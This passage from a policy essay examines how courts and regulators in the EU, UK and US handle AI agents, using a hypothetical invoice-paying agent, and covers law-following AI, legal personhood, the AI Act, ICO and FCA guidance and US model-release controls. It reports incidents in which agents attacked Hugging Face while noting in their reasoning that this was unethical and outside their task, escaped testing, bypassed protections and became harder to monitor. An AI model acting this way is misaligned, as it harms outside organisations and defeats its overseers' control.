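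The idea works less well for the attack on Hugging Face. If only a person can access a computer, and must do so intentionally, it is hard to say who accessed Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff didn't intend it, and its agents aren't people. Unlike in Perplexity's case, the company's own machines made the contact, but that doesn't show intent. Negligence fits these facts better because it depends on whether OpenAI took enough care, not on intent.

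### Agents that obey the law, or have a place in it

Some scholars want the law to apply to agents more directly. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when the principal orders them. The law would place duties on agents without giving them rights. If a director told the invoice agent to backdate a bill to reduce the firm's tax, the agent would refuse. A human bookkeeper might refuse partly for fear of prosecution, and the proposal aims to replace that restraint when software takes over the job. The case for this design is strongest in government, where officials who refuse unlawful orders are an important limit on power.

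The main objection to requiring agents to follow the law is that the law is often unclear. An agent can recognise a forged invoice more easily than an unfair payment term, and many offences depend on what somebody intended. An agent that refused to do anything of doubtful legality would be useless, but one that confidently made its own judgements would substitute the developer's view of the law for a court's. Agents working across borders also face conflicting laws, and some governments have laws that nobody should want a machine to enforce perfectly. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws agents should follow. Starting with clear and serious crimes, such as fraud and hacking, would avoid most of these difficulties.

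A duty for agents to follow the law would still need technical controls, such as permissions and monitoring, to enforce it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they carried on.

Legal personality would go further by letting an agent own money, make contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter, and the EU did not adopt it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

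Companies could avoid paying damages by registering their agents as legal persons. Suppose the product maker registered the invoice agent as a person and gave it £1,000. If twenty firms each lost £4,800 through it, their claims would total £96,000, but the agent could pay only £1,000. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made a similar objection in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), warning that people could use artificial persons as a shield. Compulsory insurance would cover the shortfall, but the law could require the maker to buy it without making its software a person. Companies are also artificial persons, but they have directors whom a court can punish, and nobody can delete a company and start an identical copy the same day, as they could with software.

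*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) defends limited rights for a different reason. It argues that a future system with its own goals would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them if it could own property, make contracts and sue. The argument depends on the system caring about what it could lose, and property rights would also let a hostile system gather resources legally. The argument has little bearing on an invoice agent, which needs an owner who pays for its mistakes.

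### What litigation can and can't fix

Courts have handled small, simple disputes well. The tribunal in Moffatt compensated a customer under an old rule about careless statements, without needing a theory of AI. The judges in Quoine extended the law of mistake to trades that no human saw. Because judges decide one set of facts at a time, they can also limit a ruling, as the Ninth Circuit did, and allow a different answer when the technology changes.

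Courts are slow, however. Perplexity allegedly needed less than a day to get around Amazon's barrier. Ten months after Amazon sued, the courts had ruled three times on a temporary order, and Amazon was rewriting its complaint. Mobley's case is now in its fourth year.

Many cases never start. Experts cited by Claims Journal say lawsuits over hiring software are rare partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used it. The firm, by contrast, knows that its money has gone, but it may have to show whether the hidden text, the model or its own settings caused the payment, and the product maker may hold the only record. A judge can order the maker to hand over a log only if someone kept one. An expert who could explain the agent's behaviour might also charge more than £4,800.

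Courts can handle harm spread over many people more easily if one company caused it. Mobley's lawyers, for example, can gather many applicants into one case against Workday. Cases are much harder when the harm comes from many defendants who each did very little. If fifty firms' agents together drained a small bank, as in the earlier example, each firm would only have moved its own money, as it was entitled to do.

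## How regulators apply existing law to agents

A regulator can question a company or order it to stop before anyone has sued, whereas a court must wait for somebody to bring a case. A regulator can also look at many companies at once. If fifty firms' agents together began to drain a small bank, as in the earlier example, a financial regulator would be one of the few bodies able to notice.

Regulators can apply general rules, which bind a company whatever technology it uses, such as a duty to keep personal data secure. Or they can write rules specifically for agents, such as a limit on how much an agent may spend in a day without human approval. The EU, the UK and the US have each taken a different approach.

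### General duties and rules for agents

Suppose a bank offers its customers an agent that pays their bills, and the agent sends one customer's rent to the wrong account. A regulator applying a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm would ask whether the bank could have expected the mistake and what it did to prevent it. A regulator applying a rule written for agents might ask only whether the agent compared the name on the account with the landlord's. A bank whose agent made that comparison poorly could comply with the rule and still breach the general duty.

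A general duty applies without anyone having to define an agent, so a seller can't avoid it by calling the product something else. But a bank may not learn what the regulator expected until something has gone wrong, and a cautious bank may decide not to launch an agent at all. A specific rule is easier to follow, and compliance is easier to check, but the rule covers only the failures its writers thought of.

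The EU decided to supplement existing law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that existing legislation gives some protection but is "insufficient" for the particular challenges of AI, partly because people often cannot find out why a system took a particular action. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, argued that regulators should not add rules or guidance prematurely, and should aim any intervention at "specific points of genuine uncertainty". Banks have an interest in lighter rules, but this is a sensible test for any proposed rule about agents, because it requires the regulator to name something that the general duty leaves unclear.

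### How an agent comes under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to AI as a whole. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the Act nor its 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, expressly addresses agents. An agent comes under the Act because of the model inside it, the job it does or the people it deals with.

The company that trained the agent's underlying model also has duties. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do, although free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties give the maker of the invoice agent some information about the model it has bought, but they don't require anyone to add a daily cap on payments.

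The Act imposes extra duties if an agent's job is on its high-risk list. If a firm used an agent to sort job applications, the agent's provider would have to manage its risks, build in logging and design it so that people could oversee it. The firm would have to assign competent staff to oversee the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the firm with the invoice agent has none of these duties.

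A transparency rule also requires providers to design agents so that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the invoice agent emails the cleaning company's owner to ask for a missing tax number, the owner should be able to tell that software wrote the message.

The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. They also added a ninth prohibited practice.

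| Rules | When they apply | Effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eight prohibited practices, such as social scoring | Since February 2025 | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | They cover the model inside it |
| Transparency | Since 2 August 2026 | It must be recognisable as AI when it writes to people |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | December 2026 | None |
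| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | None |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | None |

An agent that ranks job applicants can therefore be used for another year before the Act's main protections for applicants apply. In the meantime, employment and data protection law cover the applicants.

### Where agents fit the Act badly

The Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose agent may not have one. Suppose a firm buys a general office agent and a manager asks it to "sort out" a vacancy. The agent reads 80 applications and returns a shortlist of five. A firm that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation for software it didn't write. The manager probably didn't know the request could have this effect, and the agent's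 maker may never hear of it.

Agents also change after launch. Some organisations that deploy high-risk systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. The template would be a good place to specify which changes count. A new tool or a higher spending limit can matter more than a new version of the model, but staff may not realise that either could require an updated assessment.

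The transparency rule is designed for exchanges with a person on the other end. If the cleaning company also uses an agent for its email, the two agents could agree on a new payment date without anyone reading the notice. The rule wouldn't help the cleaning company's agent check who it was dealing with, because that check requires identity standards that NIST and others are still developing.

The Act is hardest to apply to an agent that is meant to stay in the laboratory. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent's escape hardly fits that definition. In the Hugging Face attack, the Commission therefore has a stronger claim over the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on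 sale, than over those that ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU's investigation had raised doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape testing.

### The first enforcement steps

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels now the world's top AI regulator. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the model rules, can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

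*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff. A small team can still be useful, since three outside investigators produced the best public account of the Hugging Face incident. But they had OpenAI's consent and free use of its model, while the AI Office's staff have to deal with every large provider, some of which may be less willing to help.

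By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November it asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged with GPT-6 Astra.

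The Commission had to ask how many incidents there were, so the companies' earlier reports probably hadn't given it a full count. An open letter to EU leaders, backed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, made the related criticism that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results, and for the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

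The EU has begun to consider agents separately. On 16 November the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on the AI Act, discussed agents as a possible topic for its future work. Any resulting rules are a long way off.

### The UK's data protection regulator

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulators apply the laws they already enforce and explain what those laws mean for agents. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has described the problems in the most detail.

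On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data, after two years of scrutiny. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments in which agents reportedly bypassed protections. Some of the agents had reached outside systems, such as Hugging Face's. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

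The ICO had already given its reasons in January. According to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO believes that organisations can control what an agent may do and what information it can reach, now and for the foreseeable future. This is convincing for the invoice agent, whose access the firm chose, but less so for agents that gain access nobody gave them. In those cases, the complaint has to be that the developer failed to contain the agent.

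The ICO also writes in *Innovation opportunities* that agents "must never take actions that break the law". No developer can promise that of today's models, so the statement is more useful as a reminder that the organisation using an agent remains responsible when the agent breaks the law.

The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents on the same day as its announcement. The 37-page document sets out six themes and, for each, describes the problem, what the ICO expects and what it wants to learn. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts the requests under each theme. The last column applies them to the invoice agent.

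| Theme | Requests | A question the firm might face |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Does the log show which agent opened a record, and would anyone notice if someone altered it? |
| Transparency | 8 | Can a self-employed cleaner find out what the agent did with their bank details? |
| Accountability | 5 | Does the product maker only follow the firm's instructions, or does it also use the data for its own ends? |
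| Automated decision-making | 5 | If the agent refuses to pay that cleaner, can the cleaner get a person to look at it? |
| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | May the agent use old invoices to guess which suppliers are short of money? |
| Lawful processing | 4 | On what legal ground may a developer train a model on people's data? |

Agents can make it hard to work out who is accountable under data protection law. The law gives most duties to the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer to a "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. The firm using an agent is usually the controller and the product maker its processor. But if the agent searches the web for a supplier's owner without specific instructions and sends the name to three outside tools, someone has to determine which of the companies involved are processors, and for whom. The ICO asks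 what developers should tell deployers so that deployers can determine this.

The UK has no law specific to agents, and the call for evidence creates no new duties. The answers will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Rijo (2026) points out in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the code will carry legal weight because the ICO must consider it when enforcing the law. The ICO also said in May that it would write guidance specifically on agents in 2026/27, according to its response to the government (ICO, 2026). In November it published *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), which applies existing law to language models and agents in online advertising.

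Data protection law covers only information about people. The ICO could act if the invoice agent leaked a customer list, but it could do very little if the agent sent £1,840 to the wrong cleaning company, unless the mistake also involved somebody's personal data.

### The UK's financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial services. Its Mills Review, published on 6 July, found that the FCA's existing rules were a sound basis for regulating AI and did not recommend a separate set. The two rules that matter most for agents are the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business.

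FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists seven recommendations for its board. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* describes what each would involve:

| Recommendation | What the FCA would do |
|---|---|
| Secure and adapt the boundary of regulation | Start by reviewing how people use general-purpose AI for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt |
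| Strengthen coordination | Agree with other authorities who does what if one AI failure hits many firms |
| Monitor the move to autonomous models | Clarify how the duties on firms and senior managers apply |
| Expand its AI Lab | Assess the models that financial firms use |
| Lay foundations for agents in finance | Lead work on how to authorise and identify agents, and hold them accountable |
| Use agents in supervision | Have AI analyse information about firms, with people making the important decisions |
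| Develop a public-interest service | Explore free, reliable AI guidance on money |

The recommendations don't bind firms, and the board can reject them. The fifth is the most useful for agents that make payments. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports the review's warning that a financial firm will probably make a person confirm every step if it can't tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake. The agent would then do little without the customer.

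The FCA followed up on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in finance. Under the guidance, the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the agent (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). The firm should be able to show that it understands how autonomous the agent is, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, including under stress.

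The guidance would affect the parties to an invoice payment differently. The firm doesn't need the FCA's permission to pay its own bills. The bank is regulated, so it should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments on an agent's instructions at all. The product maker has the most reason for concern, because it may need authorisation if it starts payments from the firm's bank account as a service. The FCA has warned that calling itself a technology provider won't change that.

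Banks still find it difficult to do what the FCA asks, because the standards for identifying agents and their permissions are unfinished. A careful bank may refuse payments from agents or ask a person to approve each one. Either response would be reasonable, but it would favour customers of the few banks that can afford to build their own system.

The FCA has also published examples of how firms use AI well and badly. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, draws on supervision and on firms' tests in the FCA's AI Lab. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the examples as help in applying the existing framework. They show firms what the regulator dislikes before they make the same mistakes, which reduces the uncertainty that comes with general duties.

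### US control over model releases

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

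Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The description is fair, because a developer that has seen the government remove a competitor's models will think hard before refusing a voluntary request. The administration has also disclosed little about how it decides. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that in early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

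These controls deal with models more than with what agents do. Testers examine a model before release, before any customer has given it a mailbox, a payment tool or a £5,000 limit. They can look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but they can't tell whether an accounting firm will later forget to set a daily cap. If the model passes, the framework does nothing to correct that mistake. Blocking the model prevents customers from using it for anything, however carefully they would have supervised it. An invoice agent that runs on an older model is unaffected either way.

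Pre-release access would also have missed most of the Hugging Face attack, because the 30-day window never applies to a research model that its developer doesn't plan to release. A US rule would catch such a case only if it covered models in internal use, as the state laws on advanced AI partly do.

Most of what agents do in the US therefore still falls under general law, including the rules on discrimination and unauthorised access that the courts applied to Workday's and Perplexity's software. NIST's work on agent identity is more relevant to the firm's practical problems than the access framework, but it is voluntary.

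### What each government can learn and stop

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Enforcement of the model rules began two years after the Act took effect | FCA guidance on agents came 20 weeks after the Mills Review | The government removed two models in the same month as the executive order |
| Expertise | 36 staff in the evaluation unit | The AI Security Institute, the FCA's AI Lab and the ICO's work with developers | Government testers, with little public detail |
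| Access to evidence | Can require documents and access to models | Strong over regulated firms, weaker over model developers | Voluntary access before release |
| Power to stop | Can restrict a model or take it off the EU market | Can stop a firm's unauthorised services or unlawful use of personal data | Can take a model off the market through export controls |

The US acted fastest, partly because it used an existing power and explained little. The EU took much longer, but developers can read its rules and use them to challenge a decision. British regulators wrote guidance quickly because they didn't need a new law, but guidance cannot give them powers they lack.

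Which system works best depends on the agent. If a new model were unusually good at hacking, the US could probably delay it soonest. The EU has the best legal tools for finding out what happened inside a developer, unless the exemption for testing prevents their use. For a bank's bill-paying agent, the FCA is better placed than either, because it can question the bank about that particular agent and hold a named executive responsible.

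These authorities cannot switch off a running agent themselves. They can order a company to do it, but someone at the company has to carry out the order. OpenAI's response to its June alarm suggests that a lot could go wrong between the order and the shutdown.

Some of the powers are also blunt. Under a UK regime for "critical third parties", the Treasury can designate a supplier on which much of the financial system depends, and regulators can bar that supplier from serving British firms if it breaks their rules. A parliamentary committee wants the Treasury to designate major AI providers. But if a dozen banks used the same model to detect fraud, barring its provider would stop their fraud checks as well as any faulty agents. Regulators would be reluctant to do that unless the banks had a replacement.

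### Whether existing law is enough

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it already makes someone responsible for what an agent does. UK regulators share this position, Financial Institutions News reports. A bank that harms a customer breaches the Consumer Duty whether a clerk, a script or an agent made the mistake. Regulators can explain such a duty in guidance and revise the guidance when the technology changes, while the EU has had to amend its AI Act before the high-risk duties applied.

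For roughly this reason, the FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. In the FCA's announcement of the Mills Review, its chair, Ashley Alder, called the principles-based approach critical to keeping up with change. There is some evidence that firms like it too. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), British banks were ahead of European rivals in testing agents for customers in December 2025, partly because the FCA let them experiment under supervision, while the AI Act had left it unclear how the EU would treat agents in finance. This is evidence that banks try more agents under the British approach, but not of whether their customers are safer.

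The best objections to relying on existing law are in the regulators' own publications. The Mills Review found that general-purpose AI products can influence what people do with their money without clearly carrying out an activity the FCA regulates. Suppose a chatbot persuades a user to move £30,000 of pension savings into a risky fund. A regulated adviser who did the same would have to show that the advice was suitable, but the chatbot's developer might not. The FCA can warn the developer that it may need authorisation, but it can't change which activities are regulated, because Parliament decides that.

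Holding senior managers accountable is a smaller problem. The review accepts that it may become harder to identify the person who was really responsible, or for managers to show that they had meaningful control. The Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on this by the end of 2026. More detailed guidance could solve much of the problem by setting out, for example, how often a bank should test an agent that pays bills and what the responsible manager should see when it fails.

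Guidance to individual firms is much less useful when the harm comes from several of them at once. Each bank could follow its guidance and still not know that others using the same model were about to make the same trade. The Mills Review therefore calls for AI tools that let the FCA look across firms. It also suggests that the FCA ask the government for stronger powers over critical suppliers, which would be new powers even if they aren't described as a law on agents.

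An agent's actions can also fall under more than one regulator. A shopping agent might leak an address, favour a seller that pays its developer and spend money without its user intending it to. In the UK, these could be matters for the ICO, the competition authority and the FCA respectively. The four regulators found in their DRCF paper that agents can trigger several sets of rules at once and expose gaps that sector-based regulation wasn't designed to handle. Joint guidance would help, but the user would still need one place to complain. Freshfields cites the review's finding that 67% of consumers were highly concerned about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong.

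The ICO also believes that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and has raised this with the government. It concedes that many of the problems with agents need technical and organisational solutions as well as policy. For example, a rule that every agent must have a traceable identity will achieve little while companies can't read each other's credentials.

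Senior officials seem to be moving away from relying on existing law alone. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has said that "technology is moving much faster" than regulators' ways of thinking. Deloitte interprets recent remarks by Rathi and Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as a growing recognition that some targeted AI rules may be needed.

UK Finance's own test would support a few such rules. General duties already make the firm responsible for its agent, so a new statute repeating this would add little. But these duties often leave unclear what a company outside finance must record about its agent's actions, when a developer must report that an agent has escaped from a test, and which regulator can demand evidence from a model's developer. Rules on those points wouldn't need a perfect definition of an agent. A duty to keep records could apply to any software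 that can move money or change other people's data without a person's approval. It would cover the invoice agent whether its maker called it an agent, an assistant or a workflow.
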